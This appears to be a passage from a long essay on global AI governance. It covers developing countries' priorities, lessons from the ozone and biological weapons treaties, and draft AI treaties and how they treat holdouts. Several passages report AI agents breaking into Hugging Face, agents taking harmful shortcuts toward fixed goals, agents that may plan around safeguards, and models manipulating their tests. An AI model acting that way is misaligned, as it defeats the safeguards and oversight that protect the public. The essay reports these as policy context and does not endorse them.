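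Before the meeting, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This ranking doesn't show how dangerous governments think AI is. A government may consider AI very dangerous and still put capacity-building first, because it thinks it can do nothing about the danger without engineers and regulators.

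The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of agreement, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET). The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four deals with catastrophic risk, though agreeing on the last means accepting the argument for cooperation.

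In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) called the meeting a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation were closing. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues convened saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape the rules, while others found the discussion abstract. The Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

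### The panel's September warning

The panel's brief on the Hugging Face intrusion, published on 21 September, addressed the danger much more directly. Bengio explained that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. All three had now been present together outside a laboratory. According to the United Nations announcement, the panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" because future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

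The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes on the web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This finding bears directly on countries without AI developers. The brief makes no recommendations. The panel's co-chairs had already declined in July to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence.

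Some critics still thought the brief was political. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that OpenAI's system did what its builders had set it up to do. On this view, harmful shortcuts followed because the builders had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, and the panel wrongly presented this careless engineering as a mysterious property of AI. Ordinary liability law would then be reason enough to act, without relying on a catastrophe that scientists dispute.

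Tucker and colleagues are right that a company's duty to pay for a break-in does not depend on any theory about AI. But liability works badly in the cases that concern other countries most. A Kenyan firm would have trouble collecting damages from an American developer, and the panel points out that some losses would be too large for any single company to cover. Both explanations can also be true, since a company can be negligent and also use training methods that produce agents that break rules. In that case, better security at one company would not fix the problem elsewhere.

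### The case for putting development first

There are two versions of the argument that talk of extreme risk does harm. The first is that such talk crowds out more urgent matters. Ministers have limited time and money, and people in their countries already suffer from sexual deepfakes, fraud and lost work, or go without AI tools that could help them. A government that sends its few AI experts to meetings about superintelligence has nobody left to check the software its hospitals are buying.

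At least one study has tested the crowding-out claim directly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments in which about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about individual opinion in two rich countries, but weaker evidence about ministries with fixed budgets, where money spent on one purpose is unavailable for another. In New Delhi, however, safety lost its place on the agenda.

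In the second version, safety rules protect the countries that are already ahead. India never joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which it regards as discriminatory because it lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. A licence for frontier AI could work in a similar way if only American and Chinese companies could afford it. Pakistan, whose relations with India are poor, made much the same point at the UN in September. It supported pacing frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

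Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. A temporary limit on the most powerful models would restrain only the United States and China, so it would help other countries catch up while it lasted. A permanent ban on training above a certain size, with exceptions for companies that had already passed it, would protect the leaders, as Pakistan fears. So would export controls on which countries may use a finished model. Pakistan's position is therefore consistent, and supporters of a slowdown could accept it without giving up anything they need.

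### Who would suffer most

The usual reply is that poorer countries have the most to lose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes the Global South as disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A safeguard tested on English-language bank fraud may not detect a Swahili scam aimed at mobile money users.

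Costa Rica is an example from before the current generation of AI. In April 2022 criminals locked computers at its finance ministry and then at other agencies, and demanded a ransom. Tax and customs systems stopped working for weeks, and in May the president declared a national emergency. Richer governments suffer such attacks too, but they usually have more specialists to call on.

Even so, "most" is too strong for some kinds of catastrophe. A country where few people are online has fewer systems for a cyberattack to break, and COVID-19 killed a smaller share of people in some poor countries than in rich ones, partly because their populations were younger. There is also little reason to think that a full loss of control would spare anyone. The claim is strongest for recovery, which depends heavily on money, hospitals and spare equipment.

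Vulnerability alone does not make AI safety a good use of a poor country's budget. Suppose a country of 50 million people can spend a sum on clinics that save 500 lives, or on safety work that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of all people, the safety work saves, on average, 5 lives in that country and about 800 worldwide. A government that answers to its own citizens will build the clinics, even if it accepts that the danger is real. This is the free-riding problem again, and the obvious remedy is for those who can better afford the safety work to pay for it.

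### What surveys show

In opinion polls, concern about AI does not simply rise with a country's wealth. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares were 34 per cent mainly concerned, 16 per cent mainly excited and 42 per cent equally both. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea, which is rich and has its own AI developers.

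Knowledge of AI differed more clearly with national income. Roughly half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Opinions in India and Kenya may therefore change a good deal as people learn more. About nine in ten Indians trusted their government to regulate AI well, so they might also follow its lead if it began to talk about catastrophic risks.

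Pew asked about AI in daily life, and a person who dislikes chatbots may never have thought about extinction. An older survey, the 2021 World Risk Poll, came closer to measuring separately whether people expect harm from AI and how they rank it against other risks. It surveyed about 125,000 people in 121 countries on whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In response, 28 per cent said "mostly harm" and 39 per cent said "mostly help". Asked to name the greatest risk to their own safety, people most often mentioned risks such as road accidents and crime. Many people thus expected harm from AI without ranking it among their main worries.

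Public views of the danger seem to vary between countries, but not with national wealth, and AI ranked low in rich and poor countries alike. The poll predates ChatGPT, so the ranking may have changed since. Neither survey measured belief in a catastrophe, so the most relevant question remains unanswered.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators had a similar argument about who should act and who should pay. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that they had "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country had a duty to protect the environment, but rich countries had a larger one, because they put more pressure on it and had more money and technology. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for industrialised countries.

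That division did not last. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no limit, became the world's largest emitter within about ten years. Governments dropped the fixed lists in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Every country now sets its own target, and rich countries are still expected to help poorer ones pay to meet theirs.

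For AI, income would be an even worse basis for dividing the work. China sides with the developing countries in UN debates, so a treaty on Kyoto's model could exempt the country whose companies publish the strongest open models. It would make more sense to base a country's duties on what it builds and hosts, for example like this:

| Duty | Which countries have it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models before release | Those with frontier developers | The developers |
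| Guard model weights | Any that hold a copy | The model's owner |
| Know who rents large amounts of computing power | Those with large data centres | The data centre operators |
| Report incidents and prosecute misuse | All | Each country, with help for poorer ones |

For a weakest-link good such as the security of model weights, every country has to meet the same standard, so countries' obligations can differ only in how much they pay.

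Poorer countries have reason to doubt that the money would come. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first reached that sum in 2022. In a statement in Geneva, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund on AI, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks such a fund may help.

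### What these countries could undermine

Putting development first has not stopped countries from supporting safety. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the Call for Control in September, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration in November. Kenya and Kazakhstan had also endorsed the New Delhi text and evidently saw no conflict between the two. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye went further and asked for a UN convention on AI.

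A country without frontier models can still weaken shared measures if it hosts computing power. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call, is building one of the world's largest AI campuses in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies. If India receives much of its promised $250 billion, it will also be an important host. For now, neither country could do much to shelter developers from stricter rules without the US government's consent, because the best chips are American designs and subject to export controls.

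Votes in the General Assembly matter less because the Assembly cannot order a company or a government to stop training a model. Developing countries have a large majority there and can create bodies like the panel over American objections. If they voted against a safety measure, they could deny it the UN's name, staff and budget. Its supporters could still go ahead among themselves, but the measure would have less legitimacy. A government will be slower to enforce a rule if it had no part in writing the rule and suspects that it protects someone else's lead.

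The larger of these countries have some market power that they aren't using. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so few AI companies would want to lose access to its market. If India required proof of safety testing before allowing a model onto its market, people in other countries would benefit too, as they do from the EU's rules. Other countries miss out on that benefit because India prefers voluntary measures, but they don't lose any protection they already have.

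Missing incident reports do more harm. At the UN Security Council in September, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Suppose 40 per cent of all incidents happen in countries that report them. If a new kind of failure occurs five times in random places, the chance that those countries see it at least once is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. But the chance is zero if the failure occurs only in Swahili and no country where people speak Swahili reports incidents.

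Weak enforcement can cause worldwide damage even when nobody disagrees about the danger. In May 2000, a computer worm spread from the Philippines to tens of millions of computers through emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", costing businesses and governments billions of dollars. Investigators soon identified a former student in Manila, but prosecutors had to drop the case. The Philippine government had never defended releasing such programs, but it had no law against it. It passed one the following month, which could not be applied to him retroactively.

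## Two older treaties that a member country failed to keep: ozone and biological weapons

Governments have been making agreements about AI only since 2023, too short a time to show how their disagreements end or what happens when a member breaks an agreement. Two older treaties on dangers that cross borders have longer records, and a member country broke each of them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and China failed to stop some of its factories from making a banned gas. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons made from germs and toxins, and the Soviet Union deceived the other members for about twenty years.

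### How the ozone treaty brought in every country

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, carry chlorine up to the ozone, and the chlorine destroys it. A tonne of CFCs does about the same damage whichever country releases it, so protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate-effort good.

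Governments disagreed widely at first. The United States wanted deep cuts, but the European Community, whose producers exported a lot of CFCs, resisted them. President Reagan's own interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly thought hats and sunglasses might be a better answer than a treaty. India and China initially stayed out because their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators and rich countries had done most of the damage. The 1987 text required members only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

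Trade restrictions made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. The original rules, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required each member to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect. From 1993, developing countries that were members could not export CFCs to non-members either. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and then stop importing those products from non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how these restrictions limited free-riding. It also reports that Scott Barrett, the economist who classified public goods by what their supply depends on, sees lessons in them for climate negotiators.

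The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose complying costs a country 40, and losing access to the whole world market would cost it 100. If members make up a share m of that market, the country does better to join once

100m > 40,

which happens when members account for more than 40 per cent of the market. If other countries pay 30 of the 40, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so in this example even the unaided country would want to join from the first day. Each new member then makes staying out more costly for the rest.

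In 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In 2009, the treaty became one of the few that every state has ratified. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's next three years, although $335 million of this was unspent money from earlier periods.

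Trade rules and aid could work more easily here than in most treaties. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty as first signed, which only halved the use of CFCs, would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits of some $3.6 trillion over more than a century. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore stood to gain from these cuts whatever other countries did, whereas Anthropic saw little to gain from stopping alone.

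The treaty's members also coped when some of them admitted they could not comply. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours announced they would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories, which had shut by the end of 2000.

### How scientists traced an illegal gas

The CFC-11 case was harder, because nobody had admitted anything. Manufacturers had used this gas mainly to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so scientists expected only leaks from old foam and equipment, and they expected those to shrink every year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had instead gone up.

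They worked this out from how fast the gas was disappearing. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a roughly constant fraction of the CFC-11 each year, so

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount present.

A molecule of CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average. When the concentration is 240 parts per trillion, sunlight therefore removes 240/57.5, or about 4.2 parts per trillion, a year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 2.1. One part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, which puts emissions at about 50,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues got 54,000 from a fuller calculation. After 2012 the concentration fell only about half as fast, and their estimate for 2014 to 2016 rose to 67,000 tonnes a year.

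The concentration of CFC-11 would also fall more slowly if winds were carrying less of it up to where sunlight destroys it. Computer models suggested that this could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, as expected if somebody in the north was releasing more of the gas. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues thought that old buildings could not be leaking so much more than before, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 in secret.

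In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations that are often downwind of the region. Gas from a nearby source appears in the readings as a short spike above the normal level. The researchers used weather data to simulate how pollution travels, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best explained the readings. In their account for Dialogue Earth, they put the increase at around 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and the surrounding area.

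That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, or possibly more, according to EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. EIA, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, had sent people to China in 2018, soon after the first paper came out, and they found foam makers using CFC-11 illegally on a wide scale in much the same region. The two kinds of evidence made a much stronger case together than either did alone, because the air measurements could not have identified a factory and a few factory visits could not have shown how much gas was escaping.

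### What the lapse cost

Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants (The Conversation, 2019), and the emissions soon fell. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review by the treaty's scientific panel, found that global emissions dropped by about 26 per cent in 2019, back to their level before 2013. Emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017.

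Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the unexpected emissions totaled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. Emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so this total equals four to fifteen months of emissions at that rate. The emissions will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

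This is a good result, though less complete than it sounds. Eastern China accounted for an estimated 60 per cent of the increase, give or take 40, and nobody has traced the rest. WMO concluded in 2022 that the observing network had too many gaps to tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. Some of the gas is also still inside new foam, which will leak for decades. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that up to 112,000 tonnes were added to foam in eastern China.

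The monitoring network that detected the lapse is weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the long-term recovery. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed building stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. Monitoring is also a shared good, and even a treaty that every country has joined can provide too little of it.

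China's government had failed to police the factories, but it had not defended them or objected to the treaty. The published measurements gave it a reason to act and some idea of where to look. The same evidence would have been much less useful against a government that was running the factories itself.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its official custodians, and took effect in 1975. It set up no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty also permits work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines. Much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons, so a legal laboratory and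 an illegal one may differ mainly in what their staff intend.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty on the first day. Over the next few years it expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. It worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, even though the Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and had donated large amounts of vaccine.

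In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, and some estimates are higher. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory and raised it with Moscow in March 1980. The Soviet government kept to its story, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present it. Several respected American scientists found the explanation plausible.

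The truth came out through people more than instruments. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples showing that the victims had breathed in the spores. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, thirteen years after the accident, that the military had caused it. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in the journal *Science* showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with the wind on 2 April 1979. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The researchers estimated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak.

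The Soviet programme seems to have continued because officials feared that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the American programme had continued in secret after President Nixon ended it in 1969, until visits to American sites in December 1991 changed his mind. In the earlier example of two rival countries, the same fear could lead either one to break its promise to go slowly with AI. Even if inspections from the 1970s onwards had never uncovered a Soviet weapon, they might have helped by showing Soviet officials that the Americans had stopped.

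Members later spent more than six years negotiating to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies, and the treaty gives nobody the power to find out who is right.

The Soviet case fits poorly with the idea that divergent national perspectives are what endanger shared measures. Officially, the Soviet Union had no disagreement with the other members. India and China, which at first refused to join the ozone treaty, could say what they wanted and get some of it. The Soviet Union asked for nothing, so the other members had nothing to negotiate about and no obvious reason to worry.

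### Which treaty AI resembles

The two treaties differ in four ways that largely explain their results, and a limit on training AI differs from a limit on publishing weights in some of the same ways:

| | Ozone treaty | Biological weapons treaty | Limit on frontier training | Limit on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, within some years | Rarely | Partly | Yes, usually at once |
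| Are there substitutes? | Yes | Yes, for most governments | Only for some purposes | Yes, for many users |
| What does staying out cost? | Trade with members | Almost nothing | Almost nothing so far | Almost nothing so far |
| How much harm can one breach do? | Little, and slowly | Potentially a great deal | Anything from none to a catastrophe | Potentially a great deal, and irreversibly |

A banned gas spreads around the world, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure it without China's permission. Published weights are even easier to detect, because a developer who wants people to use a model has to tell them where to find it. Testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute can then download the model and measure what it can do. Someone who leaked a stolen model anonymously would be harder to identify, but the breach would still be obvious.

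Training is much closer to the biological case. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. But outsiders cannot tell from its size whether its computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, just as they could not tell from a fermenter whether Biopreparat was making a vaccine. Nothing leaks into the air that would reveal the difference. Draft AI treaties therefore propose various methods of verification.

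Until such methods work, insiders may be the best source of evidence, as they were in the Soviet case. Some of the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement would probably speak up if their company secretly broke a limit. But an engineer in California can talk to a journalist at much less risk than one in a closed military institute. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would therefore expose violations in open societies more often than in secretive ones, and governments of open societies would know that when deciding whether to sign.

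Detection would also have to be much faster than it was for CFC-11. Emissions began to rise in 2013, the first paper appeared in 2018, and the source became known in 2019. The ozone layer could withstand a six-year delay. In AI, where leads last only months, a country that broke a training limit for even one year could gain a large advantage over those that kept it.

A loophole can do harm even when everyone obeys the rules. The ozone treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from these exempt uses are slowing the recovery. Negotiators of an AI limit would be tempted to similarly exempt models that a company uses only in its own research, which could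 leave systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face outside the limit.

### Substitutes and the price of staying out

Chemical companies could replace CFCs with other products and make money from them. DuPont, then the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Consumers who bought new refrigerators barely noticed the change. Biological weapons had substitutes too. Nixon could give them up partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and American generals saw little use for biological ones, although the Soviet military evidently saw more.

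The most advanced AI models have good substitutes for many purposes, but not for being ahead of a rival, which matters most to the leading countries. A bank or clinic can usually manage with a year-old model, and a country that only wants better public services would lose little from a temporary limit on training. But a government that wants to be ahead may value a forbidden model more once its rival has agreed not to build one, whereas nobody wanted CFCs more because other countries had given them up.

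A substitute may also create a new problem. The ozone treaty pushed manufacturers towards hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly affect ozone but warm the climate strongly, so members had to limit those too in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. A treaty that capped the computing power used to train an AI model would give developers a strong reason to get more ability out of smaller training runs. Members would need to be able to change the cap without negotiating a new treaty, as the ozone treaty's members have done with their limits several times.

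A country that stays outside the biological weapons treaty loses little except some reputation. Israel has never signed it and has lost no trade as a result. Similarly, a country that ignores the AI declarations of 2026 gives up nothing. The European Union can exclude companies from its market if they break its rules, but it has no penalty for a government that refuses to limit training.

Copying the ozone treaty's trade ban for AI would be difficult for two reasons. First, the ban worked because the biggest consumers of CFCs were members from the start. The best AI chips are American designs, so a threat to withhold them depends on the United States, which has refused to sign the main declarations. Second, customs officers can stop a shipment of gas cylinders much more easily than a download. Trade penalties in an AI treaty would therefore have to target chips and paid services, and would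 do little to stop free models from spreading.

Trade rules also do nothing by themselves about members who cheat. China belonged to the ozone treaty when its factories broke the ban, and the Soviet Union belonged to the biological weapons treaty when it built Biopreparat. Publicity was enough to stop the cheating in China, because the government had more to gain from the treaty than from a few foam makers.

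### How much harm one breach can do

The ozone treaty could withstand a slow response because the harm grew in proportion to the gas released. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that each million tonnes of CFC-11 delays ozone recovery by about three years. If the illegal production had continued at the same rate for twice as long, the delay would have roughly doubled, but it would still have been short compared with the decades that recovery takes. One careless member therefore reduced everyone's protection slightly, as expected for an aggregate-effort good.

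With biological weapons, by contrast, one country's violation could endanger every country. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk stayed fairly local because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another and because the wind carried the spores over the edge of the city. But an escape of smallpox from the same programme could have brought back a disease that the world had just spent more than a decade eradicating, and the other members' compliance would have protected nobody.

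The harm from breaching an AI limit could fall anywhere between these cases. If a country secretly trained a model slightly above a cap and the model turned out to be harmless, the other countries would have lost some trust and perhaps some sales. If the model escaped control, their own restraint might not protect them. The ozone treaty's negotiators had a fairly good idea of what a tonne of CFC-11 would do, but nobody can predict with much confidence how harmful a breach of an AI limit would be. This makes it hard to decide how much intrusion and expense verification is worth.

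Publishing a dangerous model, like releasing a gas, cannot be undone. But thousands of people could have copies within a day, so most of the harm would not build up over years, and closing the company a week later would achieve very little. Unlike CFC-11, which sunlight slowly destroys, the copies would never wear out. The model could still become less dangerous as people repair the software it could attack, but that depends on each country's defences. A treaty that had failed to prevent the release could do little more than help weaker countries improve theirs.

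## Draft AI treaties and how they deal with countries that stay out

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the ozone treaty penalised countries for staying out. No treaty yet limits the training of frontier models, but researchers have drafted or outlined several. The proposals differ most in how they treat holdouts, meaning countries that stay outside an agreement or refuse one of its terms. When a country that can build frontier models or host their training refuses, the others have to win it over, penalise it, stop it by force or accept its refusal.

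### A ban backed by force

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades.

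The draft limits training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

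Members would also have to register their chips. Within 120 days, they would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. Research into better training methods would largely stop, and members could not allow anyone to publish or teach the prohibited parts.

A non-member could not normally buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from any member. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would usually start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it would face the same threats as any other non-member.

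Under international law, a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. To deal with states that stay out, Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter mentions self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. The draft's precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes show that states sometimes use force in this way, but they don't show that it works. North Korea, another precedent, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

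The draft has no good way to handle a refusal to join by the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. Even after joining, either country could block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the two would be the only founding members of the treaty's council, which must approve such inspections by consensus.

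### Agreements that leave outsiders alone

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a milder "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. National AI safety institutes would test models during training, and a government would have to pause the work if its institute found the risk unacceptable. Companies that rent out computing power would have to know who their customers were.

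*International Agreements on AI Safety* says that the United States and China must both join, but its recommended provisions don't cover countries that stay out. If China refused to join, the members would presumably keep applying the rules to their own developers while China continued developing AI without them. The paper also reviews other people's proposals and finds trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining, yet oddly, the treaty it recommends includes neither.

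Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, suggests a narrower bargain in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman argues that the U.S. and Chinese governments don't need to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI if they agree about catastrophic risks. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When a sign appeared, developers would slow or stop specified work before models gained a dangerous ability.

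Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences severe enough that countries do better by complying. How much detection this takes depends on the penalty. If a country gains 10 by cheating and loses 15 when others catch it, it can expect a net loss from cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 10/15, or two-thirds. If the penalty is 30, the threshold falls to one-third. A severe penalty can therefore make up for weak inspection, provided that a country considering cheating believes the others would impose it.

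Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force deals with holdouts without a treaty by publishing lists of countries with weak controls, including non-members. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average.

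The United Arab Emirates went on the list in 2022, tightened its controls and came off in 2024. But the task force has never listed the United States, even though its 2016 evaluation found that the country failed the standard on identifying who owns companies. An AI version of the list would probably work on small countries that host data centres but have much less effect on the countries that build the models.

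### Sabotage instead of signatures

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that treaties would restrain a determined country, because armed forces want many of the abilities that a pause would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Whether or not it had signed a treaty, a country that made a bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project.

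*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally, the threat alone would deter countries from pursuing provocative projects.

Deterrence requires no new institution, and the major powers already have some of the means. But it also creates a risk of war, which a treaty is supposed to reduce. If each act of sabotage had a 3 per cent chance of starting a war, ten acts would have about a 26 per cent chance of starting one. An attack on chip factories in Taiwan would also do enormous economic damage to countries that had no part in the dispute.

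Attacking a rival's AI projects is riskier when governments disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Under nuclear deterrence, governments threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a government would have to act on a forecast that a rival's model was about to become dangerous. A government that expects superintelligence within a year may consider an air strike on a data centre self-defence, but a rival that thinks superintelligence is decades away will see an unprovoked attack on a building that serves banks and hospitals. The attacker would also need to know what the rival was training, as treaty inspectors would.

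### When joining pays

Economists have studied a less violent way to deal with holdouts. William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015, whose members would limit their emissions and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. In Nordhaus's model, climate agreements without penalties achieved very little, while a fairly small tariff could hold a large group together. A country does better to join when

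cost of staying out > gain from staying out.

Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out of an AI agreement, because its developers and data centres face no limits. If it loses 15 in trade and chips, it is 5 worse off outside and should join. If it can supply itself and loses only 5, it is 5 better off outside. Some invented figures show how this might apply to different countries:

| Country | Who is in the club | Gain from staying out | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
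|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small host country | The US and its allies | 10 | 15 | Join |
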